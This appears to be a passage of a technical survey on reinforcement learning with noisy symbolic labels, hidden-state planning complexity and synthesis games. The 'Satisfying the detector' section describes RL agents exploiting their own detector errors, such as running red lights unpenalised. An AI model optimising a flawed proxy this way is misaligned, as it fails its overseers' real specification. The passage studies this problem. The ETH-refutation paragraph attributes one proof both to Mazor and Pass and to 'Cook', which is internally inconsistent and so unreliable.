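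If part of the state is hidden, the labels can give the agent information it cannot get elsewhere. In one counterexample, the environment is in one of two states with equal probability and stays there. The two states look the same, but a different action earns a reward of 1 in each. Without labels, the agent can only guess and earns 0.5 per step on average. If the agent can see a proposition that is true in only one of the states, it earns 1 on every step after the first.

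### Three ways to track the automaton state

In Li and colleagues' running example, a robot on a small grid must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain worthless iron pyrite. The robot knows its position but can't tell the metals apart. Its detector estimates the probability that each cell contains gold, giving 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other. Since the robot observes the full state, the theorem applies. An optimal policy goes to a gold cell, digs once and returns, without using the detector.

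A learner that does use the detector has to turn its outputs into an estimate of the automaton's state. Li and colleagues compare three methods:

- Naive tracking trusts the detector. It treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5 and moves the automaton accordingly. After one dig at the cell rated 0.6, it is certain that the robot has gold.
- Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a belief, which is a probability for each automaton state, and updates it as if the detector's errors at different steps were independent.
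- Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) predicts the automaton state directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network trained on runs with known automaton states.

Write b_t(u) for the probability of automaton state u at step t, and M_t(σ) for the probability that the detector gives to the set of propositions σ. IBU computes

b_t(u) = Σ b_{t−1}(u′) · M_t(σ),

where the sum covers all pairs (u′, σ) for which σ moves the automaton from u′ to u.

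If the robot keeps digging at the cell rated 0.3, each dig multiplies the probability of "no gold" by 0.7, so after k digs the belief in "has gold" is 1 − 0.7^k.

| Digs at the same cell | IBU's belief in "has gold" | Belief justified by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The contents of a cell never change, so either every dig there yields gold or none does, and in this case none does. The formula would be correct for ten different cells, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of gold.

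On a small grid, the learner can avoid the mistake by updating the belief only the first time it digs in each cell. This fix is hard to extend to camera images, because the robot rarely sees the same image twice, but similar views of the same rock tend to produce the same error.

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, with an ideal detector, it always produces the correct probabilities for the automaton state given the history. When the agent observes the full state, an ideal detector always returns the true labels, and all three methods are consistent. Only TDM remains consistent when part of the state is hidden.

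A small example shows why IBU fails. The environment is in state A or state B with equal probability and stays there, and a proposition that is true only in A moves the automaton forward. Each observation has an even chance of revealing the state. After one uninformative observation, the automaton has moved forward with probability 0.5. If the next observation reveals B, the correct probability drops to 0, because the proposition was never true. IBU cannot make this correction because no transition leads back from the later automaton state, so the probability it assigns to that state can never fall.

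### Four environments and the resulting behaviour

Li and colleagues tested the methods in Gold Mining and three larger environments, with eight training runs for each method:

- In Traffic Light, a vehicle must drive through an intersection to collect a package and then return home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. If it runs a red light, the penalty arrives only when it gets home.
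- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which until it enters the kitchen.
- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written instruction and then enter a portal.

The detectors in these three were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps). In Traffic Light and Kitchen, detector training continued on new data while the policy learned, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures there.

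| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs at the pyrite cell rated 0.6, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cell | digs at several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
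| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

The light is red less than half the time, so when the vehicle reverses, the naive method records that it has not run a red light. The same cut-off of one half happens to help in Kitchen. Each chore has only a 1/3 chance of being done, so the method treats them all as not done, and the robot goes in to check.

IBU avoids the red light because its belief includes the risk of a violation. In Kitchen, it makes the same mistake as in the gold mine. Outside the kitchen, the detector gives each chore a 1/3 chance of being done at every step, and IBU treats each step as a new chance. After ten steps, its belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98 per cent. Its belief that all three are done is about 95 per cent, but the correct probability is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent.

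TDM learned about as fast and as well as an agent with the true labels in all four environments. A policy with memory but no information from the reward machine made little progress in any of them. In Colour Matching, all three methods produced good policies, although only TDM tracked the automaton accurately on random runs. The detectors were unreliable mainly when the car was just within or just out of reach of a pillar, and a trained policy could avoid the problem by driving closer. An agent's choices can therefore reduce detector errors as well as exploit them.

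Li and colleagues also tried the general-purpose model GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, by asking it for the colour of the vehicle's cell in an image. Without training on the task, it was nearly as effective as the custom detector. However, a better image model cannot solve the reversing problem, because the light's colour isn't visible when the vehicle reverses.

### Satisfying the detector instead of the specification

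The vehicle's tracked automaton state shows no violation when it reverses through a red light, and the cleaning robot's belief shows three finished chores while it waits outside the kitchen. Both agents have satisfied the specification according to their detectors, but not in fact. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes such behaviour as exploiting errors in the agent's own model. The paper also varies the size of the detector's errors in a similar mining task. The naive method coped with small errors but failed as soon as the detector put any cell on the wrong side of 0.5. IBU did poorly overall, usually because it dug repeatedly in one square.

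True rewards during training don't prevent this, probably because the policy learns how to act in each estimated automaton state. In Gold Mining, the value of an action is an average over automaton states, weighted by the belief. Another dig shifts weight from "no gold" to "has gold", which makes going to the depot look better whatever the cell contains. In Traffic Light, the naive estimate when the vehicle gets home is the same whether the light was red or green, so it does not help the learner predict the penalty.

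The risk is greater if the detector also supplies the reward. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a labelling function on a fixed set of labelled runs and then use it to compute all the rewards for new tasks, so the agent never receives a true reward. Judged by the true labels, the agent learned a variety of tasks in an image-based grid and a simulated robot environment. But it optimizes for the learned labels, and the best policy for those may differ from the best one for the task.

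A detector with high average accuracy can still mislead an agent, because the agent chooses where to go. Suppose a detector labels 99 of 100 cells correctly but mistakes the cell nearest the robot for gold. A robot trained on rewards from this detector digs in that cell in every run and never finds gold.

### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

The methods so far are given the automaton. Prob-IRM, which Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced for grid worlds, learns it from noisy labels. The 2026 article by Parac and colleagues extends the method to continuous states. It alternates between learning an automaton and learning a policy:

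1. Run episodes and record the probability of each proposition at every step. From each episode, draw ten definite label sequences according to these probabilities.
2. Search for the automaton with the lowest total cost, which adds its size to a penalty for every sequence it classifies wrongly. An improbable sequence has a small penalty, so the search can ignore it.
3. Train a policy whose input includes the IBU belief over the new automaton's states.
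4. Compare the belief at the end of each episode with the true outcome. If they disagree too much on average, learn a new automaton and restart the policy.

At each step, the policy's reward is the increase in the believed probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the believed probability of the rejecting state. The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so without discounting and reward shaping, the total is the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure, apart from a small contribution from the starting belief. The agent is therefore trained to maximize its belief in success. The true outcome matters only because it can end the episode and the method uses it to correct the automaton.

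Parac and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a detected event really occurred. Even the lowest level involves little noise, because with coffee in 2 of 108 cells, a sensor has to be right in 99.5 per cent of its readings to reach a confidence of 0.8. In the main experiments, noise affected only the sensors for the first events the task required.

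At every noise level, Prob-IRM solved three tasks in a continuous environment with moving balls and two of three office tasks. On the ball tasks, it performed about as well as an agent with a handcrafted automaton. On the third office task, which required visiting four places in order, it did worse at the 0.8 noise level because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that assumes its labels are correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it.

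With a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If the robot passes each place once, about 51 per cent of the sampled sequences include every visit when there are three places, but only 33 per cent do when there are five, so the search has fewer correct examples to learn from.

When the coffee and office sensors were both noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted automaton. With the handcrafted automaton, every step added a little probability to "delivered", until the episode could end too early. The automaton learned by Prob-IRM accumulated this probability more slowly.

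Prob-IRM inherits IBU's independence assumption. Parac and colleagues show that if a robot stays in one cell and its coffee sensor keeps responding, the belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. They report that this had minimal practical impact in their experiments. If the sensor repeats the same error in the same cell, the belief should stay at 0.65. If each reading has a fresh, independent error, three detections justify a belief above 0.9999. But with independent errors, a detection followed by no detection should lower the belief to 0.02, but IBU leaves it at about 0.65.

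The method also has no convergence guarantee. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent must visit either A or B. On this task, Prob-IRM alternates forever between an automaton that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. They consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch needs exponentially more episodes. By the hundredth automaton, it takes about 500 million.

### Learning the detector from rewards

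A true reward also contains information about the labels. If a run earns the reward for delivering coffee, the robot must have passed a coffee machine. Elena Umili and colleagues use this information in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) to train a detector without any labelled observations. A neural network turns each observation into a probability p_t(j) for every symbol j. The known automaton then predicts the reward:

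q_t = Σ p_t(j) · q_{t−1} T_j and r_t = q_t R,

where q_t is the belief over automaton states, T_j contains the transitions for symbol j, and R contains the rewards. Each operation is differentiable, so the learner can compare the predicted rewards with the true ones and adjust the network by gradient descent.

Rare rewards make this difficult. In one example, a successful run shows only that its last observation was lava, a door or a pickaxe. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) found that training on many formulas at once provides enough information. The trained agent performed nearly as well as one given the true labels, including on new formulas. The paper used only formulas that a finite record can prove true, such as F h.

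*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the automaton as well, by making the entries of T and R trainable. Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks in which the agent received either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks without an automaton. The advantage was greatest on tasks with places to avoid, because each violation brought an immediate penalty.

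The formula for q_t is the same as IBU's update, so it has the same problem with repeated errors. But in these environments the observation determines the label, so a perfectly trained network would make no errors. With hidden state, even a perfectly trained network would not make the update correct.

These methods still need different kinds of true information during training:

| Method | What the user supplies | True information needed during training |
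|---|---|---|
| TDM | reward machine | rewards, and runs with known automaton states |
| Prob-IRM | sensors with known error rates | when each episode ends and whether it succeeded |
| Neural reward machines | automaton | rewards |
| Multi-task version | formulas, with exactly one proposition true at a time | rewards |
| Fully learnable version | number of symbols | rewards |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | reward machine | labelled runs, but no rewards |

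TDM's labelled runs must come from the specific task, since each reward machine has its own states. Li and colleagues warn that the data may contain too few examples of rare transitions. The naive method and IBU can reuse their detectors in any task with the same propositions.

### When the guarantee survives

The PAC guarantee still holds if the learner receives true rewards, the state is fully observed and there is a deadline. The learner can ignore the detector and treat every history as a separate state, as in the general proof for continuous objectives. The only drawback is that this takes more samples, because there are far more histories than product states. Without a deadline, Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies even to learners with perfect labels.

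Without true rewards or labels, the guarantee fails even in the limit. Suppose one of two cells contains gold and the other pyrite, the detector gives both the same rating, and the robot may dig only once. In a second world, the gold and pyrite are swapped. As in the impossibility proof, the learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it fails at least half the time in one of them, however many samples it has. A single true reward would show which cell has the gold.

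If the detector is wrong with probability at most e at each step, whatever has happened before, then a run of H steps contains an error with probability at most H·e. A policy's success rate according to the detector therefore differs from its true success rate by at most H·e. If a learner finds the best policy for the detector's labels, that policy's true success rate is within 2·H·e of the best possible. For e = 0.001, this bound is 0.02 over 10 steps, but over 1,000 steps it is 2, which is useless because success rates can't differ by more than 1. The pyrite cell rated 0.6 violates the condition on the detector's errors, because the naive method mislabels it on every visit.

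If part of the state is hidden, a learner with true rewards and a deadline can still find the best policy that uses only its observations. That policy may be much worse than the best one with access to the labels. In the two-state example, it earns half as much per step. Without a deadline, finding the best policy when state is hidden is undecidable in general, even for a planner that knows the model.

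## Hidden state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a planner that knows every transition probability may still not know which state the agent is in. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) assumes a finite set of observations and a known function O, where O(y | s) is the probability of observing y in state s. A policy can use only past actions and observations.

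### Beliefs as states

Suppose a robot's gripper either works or is broken. Each lift breaks a working gripper with probability 0.1, and a broken one stays broken. After each lift a sensor reports "ok" or "fault", and it is right 80 per cent of the time. The robot's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has done and observed. If it currently believes that the gripper is broken with probability 0.2, it updates this belief in two steps:

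1. The lift may have broken the gripper, so the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.
2. The sensor reports "fault". A broken gripper and this report occur together with probability 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224, and a working gripper and this report with probability 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. The new belief is 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.144), or about 0.61.

An "ok" report would have lowered the belief to about 0.09. In general, after action a and observation y,

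b′(s′) = O(y | s′) · Σ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / C,

where the sum runs over all states s and C makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) credits this reformulation to a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues. But the new MDP usually has infinitely many states. If the gripper is known to work at the start, one, two and three "fault" reports in a row give beliefs of 0.31, 0.71 and 0.92. Each further "fault" report raises the belief, but never to 1, so two hidden states produce infinitely many beliefs. The synthesis algorithm cannot list them or search them for end components.

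Rounding makes the list of possible beliefs finite, but it can still be long. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 beliefs over two states, about 20 million over 20 states and about 8 billion over 40. Without a deadline, the rounding errors can also keep adding up.

### Undecidable with a complete model

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can determine, for every POMDP with a known model, whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. It proves the same for whether some policy's infinite-horizon reward exceeds a threshold, with or without discounting.

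The problem is already undecidable when the observations contain no information. A policy is then just a sequence of actions, and the POMDP is a probabilistic automaton, a finite machine that reads the sequence and changes state at random. Such a machine can compare two numbers of any size. Suppose the agent presses button a n times and button b m times, then stops. The machine secretly picks one of three tests at the start:

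- With probability 1/4, it holds a token that survives each press of a with probability 1/4. The agent succeeds if the token is gone at the end, which has probability 1 − 4^(−n).
- With probability 1/4, it does the same for b, and the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 4^(−m).
- With probability 1/2, the token survives each press of either button with probability 1/2, and the agent succeeds if it is still there, which has probability 2^(−n−m).

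The overall probability of success is

1/2 − (2^(−n) − 2^(−m))² / 4,

which equals 1/2 if n = m and is smaller otherwise. For n = 10 and m = 11 it falls short by only 0.00000006. The shortfall shrinks further as the numbers grow, so any fixed rounding of beliefs eventually misses it.

A machine with two counters can run any program, and the agent can write out the run as a series of button presses. The environment then checks one randomly chosen step by comparing numbers. Some policy succeeds with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the program halts, because only then does a complete and correct run exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

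A user who accepts a small error might not care about a shortfall of 0.00000006. Allowing that error makes the problem solvable with discounting, because the planner can ignore everything after a fixed number of steps. The longer version of the proof, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, shows that without discounting even approximation is undecidable, using constructions in which the best policy succeeds either almost always or almost never.

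A planner can still approximate the optimal success probability from below. It can compute the best policy for a deadline of one step, then two, then three, and the success probabilities rise towards the optimum because every successful run succeeds after finitely many steps. But these values don't show how large the remaining gap is. In a known MDP, the upper bound of bounded value iteration limits that gap once the planner has collapsed the end components. No program can compute such a bound for every POMDP. So even with the complete model, a planner in general can't determine how close it is to the optimum, and a learner without a known p_min has the same limitation.

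No learner that always returns a finite-memory policy can have a PAC guarantee for reaching a goal in every POMDP. If one had such a guarantee, a planner could use its model as a simulator to train the learner. The returned policy and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, so the planner could calculate the policy's success probability exactly. With high probability, the result would be close to the optimal success probability, which no program can approximate for every POMDP. Knowing p_min restores the guarantee in a fully observed MDP, but in a POMDP neither p_min nor the transition graph helps, because the planner can read both from its model and give them to the learner. A bound on the time a good policy needs would help, since it sets a deadline, but no program can always compute one from the model.

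### What a planner can still decide

With a deadline, there are finitely many histories, so a planner can work backwards through all of them. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the gripper has about a billion possible sequences of reports after 30 lifts. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Golowich and colleagues note that later work showed the same for finding a policy within a constant ε of optimal.

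Some questions without a deadline are decidable too. If the agent must reach a goal with probability 1, the planner can ignore the exact belief and record only the set of possible states. There are at most 2^|S| such sets, so the search is finite.

Whether a question is decidable depends on the objective and on how certain success has to be. In a robust POMDP, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from known sets, as in the robust MDPs described earlier. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) examine which questions are decidable for these models in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. They prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games with hidden information, so results about the games carry over. The table covers the case in which the adversary sees the state and the agent does not. "Exponential" means EXPTIME-complete,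 so an algorithm exists, but every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

| Objective | On every run | With probability 1 | With probability as close to 1 as desired | With at least a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe (G up) | exponential | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Reach a goal (F h) | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
| Again and again (G F check) | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
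| Eventually forever (F G up) | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Any omega-regular objective | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

If the agent observes the state, every question in the table is decidable. The questions in the last column are then in both NP and coNP, so both yes and no answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which each set contains a single distribution, so the algorithms in the table also apply to it. If the adversary also has only partial information, nobody knows whether the probability-1 questions for F h and G F check are decidable.

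*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee et al., 2013) shows that limiting the policy to finite memory makes some questions about ordinary POMDPs decidable. Deciding whether such a policy can satisfy an omega-regular objective with probability 1, or with positive probability, is then EXPTIME-complete. The question remains undecidable for a given probability between 0 and 1, because the amount of memory a policy may need is not known in advance.

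Limiting policies to finite memory can exclude good ones. Suppose a robot must keep restarting a machine forever. Each restart leaves the machine hot, and it then has an even chance of cooling down in each minute. The robot can't see whether the machine has cooled, and restarting it while it is hot destroys it. A robot that always waits 10 minutes has a 1/1,024 chance of destroying the machine at each restart, so it destroys the machine eventually with probability 1, as does every robot with a finite-memory policy. A robot that waits 10 minutes, then 11, then 12 and so on succeeds forever with probability above 0.998, but it needs unbounded memory to keep count.

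### A lock that gives no feedback

Hidden state can make learning take many attempts even when planning is easy. For example, a lock might have a combination of 20 binary digits and a display that shows only how many digits the agent has entered. The hidden state is whether the digits so far are correct. The lock opens only if all 20 are correct, and otherwise the agent starts again. A planner opens the lock on the first attempt because the model contains the combination.

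A learner finds out only whether each combination it tries works. After any number of failures, all the remaining combinations are equally likely. To have a 90 per cent chance of knowing the right one, the learner needs about 944,000 attempts, or about 990 billion for 40 digits. Optimistic exploration does not help. It needed at most 230 steps in the 20-state chain from the section on sample costs, but there the learner could see when a wrong action had sent it back to the start. The PAC guarantee still holds because the task has a deadline, but the number of samples now has to grow exponentially with the horizon.

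A weak signal removes this barrier. Suppose a light comes on after each digit, and is green with probability 0.6 if all the digits so far are right and 0.4 if any is wrong. The learner can then find the combination one digit at a time. It enters the digits it already knows, tries a 0 next, and notes the colour. By Hoeffding's inequality, 300 attempts per digit, or 6,000 in total, are enough to get all 20 digits right with probability at least 95 per cent. For 40 digits, about 13,400 attempts in total are enough.

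### Informative observations

Golowich and colleagues use a general condition of this kind, called γ-observability. Any two beliefs b and b′ must lead to noticeably different observations:

Σ | O(y | b) − O(y | b′) | ≥ γ · Σ | b(s) − b′(s) |,

where O(y | b) is the probability of observing y if the state is drawn from b. The first sum runs over observations and the second over states. For the lock without a light γ is 0, and with the light it is 0.2. The condition says nothing about the transitions, which a designer often can't change, whereas better sensors can raise γ.

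Observability also makes planning easier, because the agent can ignore the distant past. If two agents start with different beliefs about the same situation, further observations bring their beliefs together on average. The planner therefore bases the policy on only the last L actions and observations. It computes a belief from these, assuming every state was equally likely beforehand, and then works backwards from the deadline. An L proportional to log(|S|·H/ε)/γ⁴ is enough for a policy within ε of optimal. For fixed γ, the running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly K^(log K) for a problem of size K, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^K.

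The theorem describes how the running time grows, but it is not useful for predicting actual running times. In the proof, each step shrinks the difference between the beliefs by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2^40, so for γ = 0.5, L would have to exceed ten trillion steps, which is longer than any realistic deadline.

For learning, Golowich and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Chi Jin and colleagues that avoids the exponential number of samples under a similar condition, but its main algorithm repeatedly calls a planning routine that is probably intractable. In a second paper in 2022, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi gave a learning algorithm for observable POMDPs that runs in quasi-polynomial time without such a routine.

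Even when any two individual states look different, two mixtures of states can produce the same observations. Suppose each of four states produces one of two observations with equal probability: A or B in state 1, C or D in state 2, A or C in state 3, and B or D in state 4. An agent that is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2 sees all four observations equally often, and so does one that is equally likely to be in state 3 or 4. Golowich and colleagues use this effect to hide logic puzzles in POMDPs.

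Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that suffices for planning. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For ρ = 0.5, at least one of the last seven guesses is right with probability above 99 per cent. Which one is right is unknown, so their planner keeps a probability for each possibility. It also runs in quasi-polynomial time for fixed ρ. Computing the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

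However, decodability does not guarantee that a learner needs few attempts. In the lock without a light, each display reading is compatible with only two hidden states, so a coin flip guesses the state correctly with probability 0.5. The lock is therefore 0.5-decodable, but a learner still needs almost a million attempts.

### A lower bound that lost its hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound that nearly matches their algorithm, but it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In 3-SAT, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause has three terms.

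The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into an observable POMDP. In each round, the environment secretly picks a clause, and the agent assigns values to all the variables, one block at a time. Each observation reveals the clause with probability γ and is otherwise random. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can use a satisfying assignment in every round and succeed with probability 1. If not, the agent has a small chance in each round of learning nothing about the clause and violating it. Over enough rounds, this lowers the best success probability to at most 1/2. For fixed γ, the POMDP has size K of about 2^(c√n) for some constant c, so a planner with running time K^(o(log K)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), which the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) rules out.

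In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH with AI-generated algorithms. An internal Claude model discovered the result in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which also has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. The following month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). The reduction from 3-SAT to planning is still correct, but a planner that beat the bound would no longer contradict anything we believe about 3-SAT. The version of the bound that Dobson and colleagues carry over to decodable POMDPs has lost its support too.

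This does not produce a faster planner. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. OpenAI's takes time 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)), while a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(√n)). For a million variables, leaving out constants, the first exponent is several hundred thousand and the second is 1,000. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

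An older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), can still support most of the lower bound. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it, SH rules out algorithms for satisfiability that take time 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the formula's length in bits and ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The new algorithms do not reach this running time for any fixed ε, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) considers SH plausible. Combined with the same reduction, SH rules out any planner with running time K^((log K)^(1−δ)) for a fixed δ above zero, because that planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ/2))). So if SH is true, the quasi-polynomial algorithm is still close to the best possible.

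The bound for POMDPs in which only individual states look different needs an even weaker assumption, that P does not equal NP. Golowich and colleagues stated it under ETH, but their POMDP is only polynomially larger than the formula, so a polynomial-time planner that came close enough to optimal would prove that P equals NP. The refutation does not affect the undecidability theorems or the EXPTIME results, because they do not depend on any unproved hypothesis.

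## Games in which the opponent's moves can only be sampled

In a POMDP, the agent may not know the state, but fixed probabilities still determine what happens next. In reactive synthesis games, a strategy has to satisfy the specification whichever allowed moves the opponent chooses. A learner, however, may have only records of how particular opponents have played.

### Solving a game backwards

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a depot while a forklift driver may get in its way. The game has five positions:

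| Position | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | robot | to 2 or to 3 |
| 2 (aisle) | driver | clear the aisle (to 5) or keep blocking it (back to 2) |
| 3 (ramp) | driver | let the robot pass (to 5) or divert it (to 4) |
| 4 (side door) | robot | to 5 or to 1 |
| 5 (depot) | nobody | the robot has won |

The planner computes the attractor of the depot, which is the set of positions from which the robot can force a win. The set starts with only position 5. Each round adds every robot position with at least one move into the set, and every driver position whose moves all lead into it.

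1. Round 1 adds position 4, because the robot can move from there to 5. It does not add position 3, because the driver could divert the robot to 4, which was not yet in the set.
2. Round 2 adds position 3, since both of the driver's moves there now lead into the set.
3. Round 3 adds position 1, because the robot can move to 3.
4. Round 4 adds nothing. The driver can stay at position 2, which is outside the set, so the computation stops.

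The robot should therefore take the ramp and, if the driver diverts it, go from the side door to the depot. This works because each move leads to a position added in an earlier round. The robot chooses such a move at positions 1 and 4, and every move the driver can make at position 3 has the same effect. Position 1 was added in round 3, so the robot reaches the depot from there in at most three moves. The proof uses no probabilities, so it holds whether the driver is careless, moves at random or has studied the robot's strategy. At position 2, the driver can likewise guarantee a win by blocking forever, whatever the robot does.

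This computation is fast once the positions are listed. Even in games with chance moves, it takes at most quadratic time, according to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026). *Lasso Games* notes that attractor strategies depend only on the current position. For a safety specification, the planner computes the positions from which the opponent can force a violation and keeps the robot out of them. Some shields rely on this computation.

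### What synthesis costs

For a general LTL formula, the tool builds a parity game by combining the original game with a deterministic automaton that gives every position an integer priority. The controller wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For G F check, a position with a check has priority 2 and every other position has priority 1. For F G up, "up" has priority 2 and "not up" has priority 3, so the controller loses if "not up" occurs infinitely often.

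Pnueli and Rosner proved that no method avoids the automaton's doubly exponential blowup in general. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows like 2^(2^n), which is already about 10^308 for n = 10. Refuting the exponential time hypothesis would not affect this bound.

Many practical specifications fit a cheaper fragment, GR(1), which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006). Its core has the form

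(G F e₁ ∧ … ∧ G F e_m) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F g_n),

which requires the controller to achieve each goal g again and again, provided that the environment makes each condition e true again and again. A tool can solve these games in time polynomial in the number of states, although 20 propositions can already produce about a million states. The conditions also let a designer rule out unreasonable opponents. If the driver must clear the aisle again and again, blocking forever is no longer allowed and the aisle becomes a winning route. The guarantee is then conditional on the driver's behaviour.

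In 2017, Cristian Calude and four co-authors showed how to solve parity games in quasi-polynomial time, a result that Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes as surprising. Parity games are in both NP and coNP, as *Lasso Games* (2026) notes, but as of 2026 nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

In a simple stochastic game, chance picks the move at some positions, and the controller tries to reach a target. The values satisfy the equation for V from the first section, with a minimum instead of a maximum at the opponent's positions. Solving it by repeated substitution can take exponentially many rounds. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, instead keep a box that contains the solution and shorten every side by an eighth each round. After 104 rounds, a side of length 1 is shorter than one millionth.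 Working out which end of each side to cut takes quasi-polynomial time, so two harder kinds of game, simple stochastic games and turn-based stochastic parity games, now have quasi-polynomial algorithms too.

At about the same time, an OpenAI model found quasi-polynomial algorithms for a related group of games (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The group includes mean-payoff games, where the players compete over a long-run average payoff. Even with these algorithms, LTL synthesis can take a lot of computation, because the size of the parity game built from a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

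Games become harder when both players move at the same time. Suppose that each second the robot either waits or crosses an aisle, while the driver either waits or drives through it. The driver can drive through only once, and the robot crashes if it crosses at that moment. If the robot's strategy is deterministic, a driver who knows the strategy can always hit the robot. A robot that crosses with probability 0.01 each second gets across with probability at least 0.99 against every driver, but no strategy guarantees a probability of 1.

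In larger games of this kind, near-optimal strategies may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that the approximate value still has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. With such strategies, even a near-optimal training opponent could make a decisive move so rarely that it never appears in the learner's data.

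### Winning every training game

Suppose the robot in the five-position game trains against a driver who always clears the aisle and diverts the robot from the ramp half the time. The robot wins every game by either route, but the aisle takes two moves and the ramp takes two or three. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.980 for the aisle and 0.975 for the ramp, so a learner that maximises this reward takes the aisle. That learner never reaches the depot against a driver who keeps blocking the aisle.

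Backward computation on the recorded moves makes the same mistake. The record contains only one move from position 2, and it leads to the depot, so round 1 adds position 2 to the attractor.

After 10,000 wins in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003, the value of q for which (1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05. This bound applies only to further games against a driver who plays the same way, and the failure rate is 1 against a driver who always blocks.

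The bound extends to another driver only if the two play similarly. If no complete game is more than c times as likely with the new driver as with the old one, the failure rate is at most 0.0003·c. Suppose the new driver is at most twice as likely to make any given move, and each game contains ten driver moves. Then c is at most 2^10, or 1,024, and the bound rises to 0.31. If the new driver makes a move that the old one never made, no finite c exists, so there is no bound.

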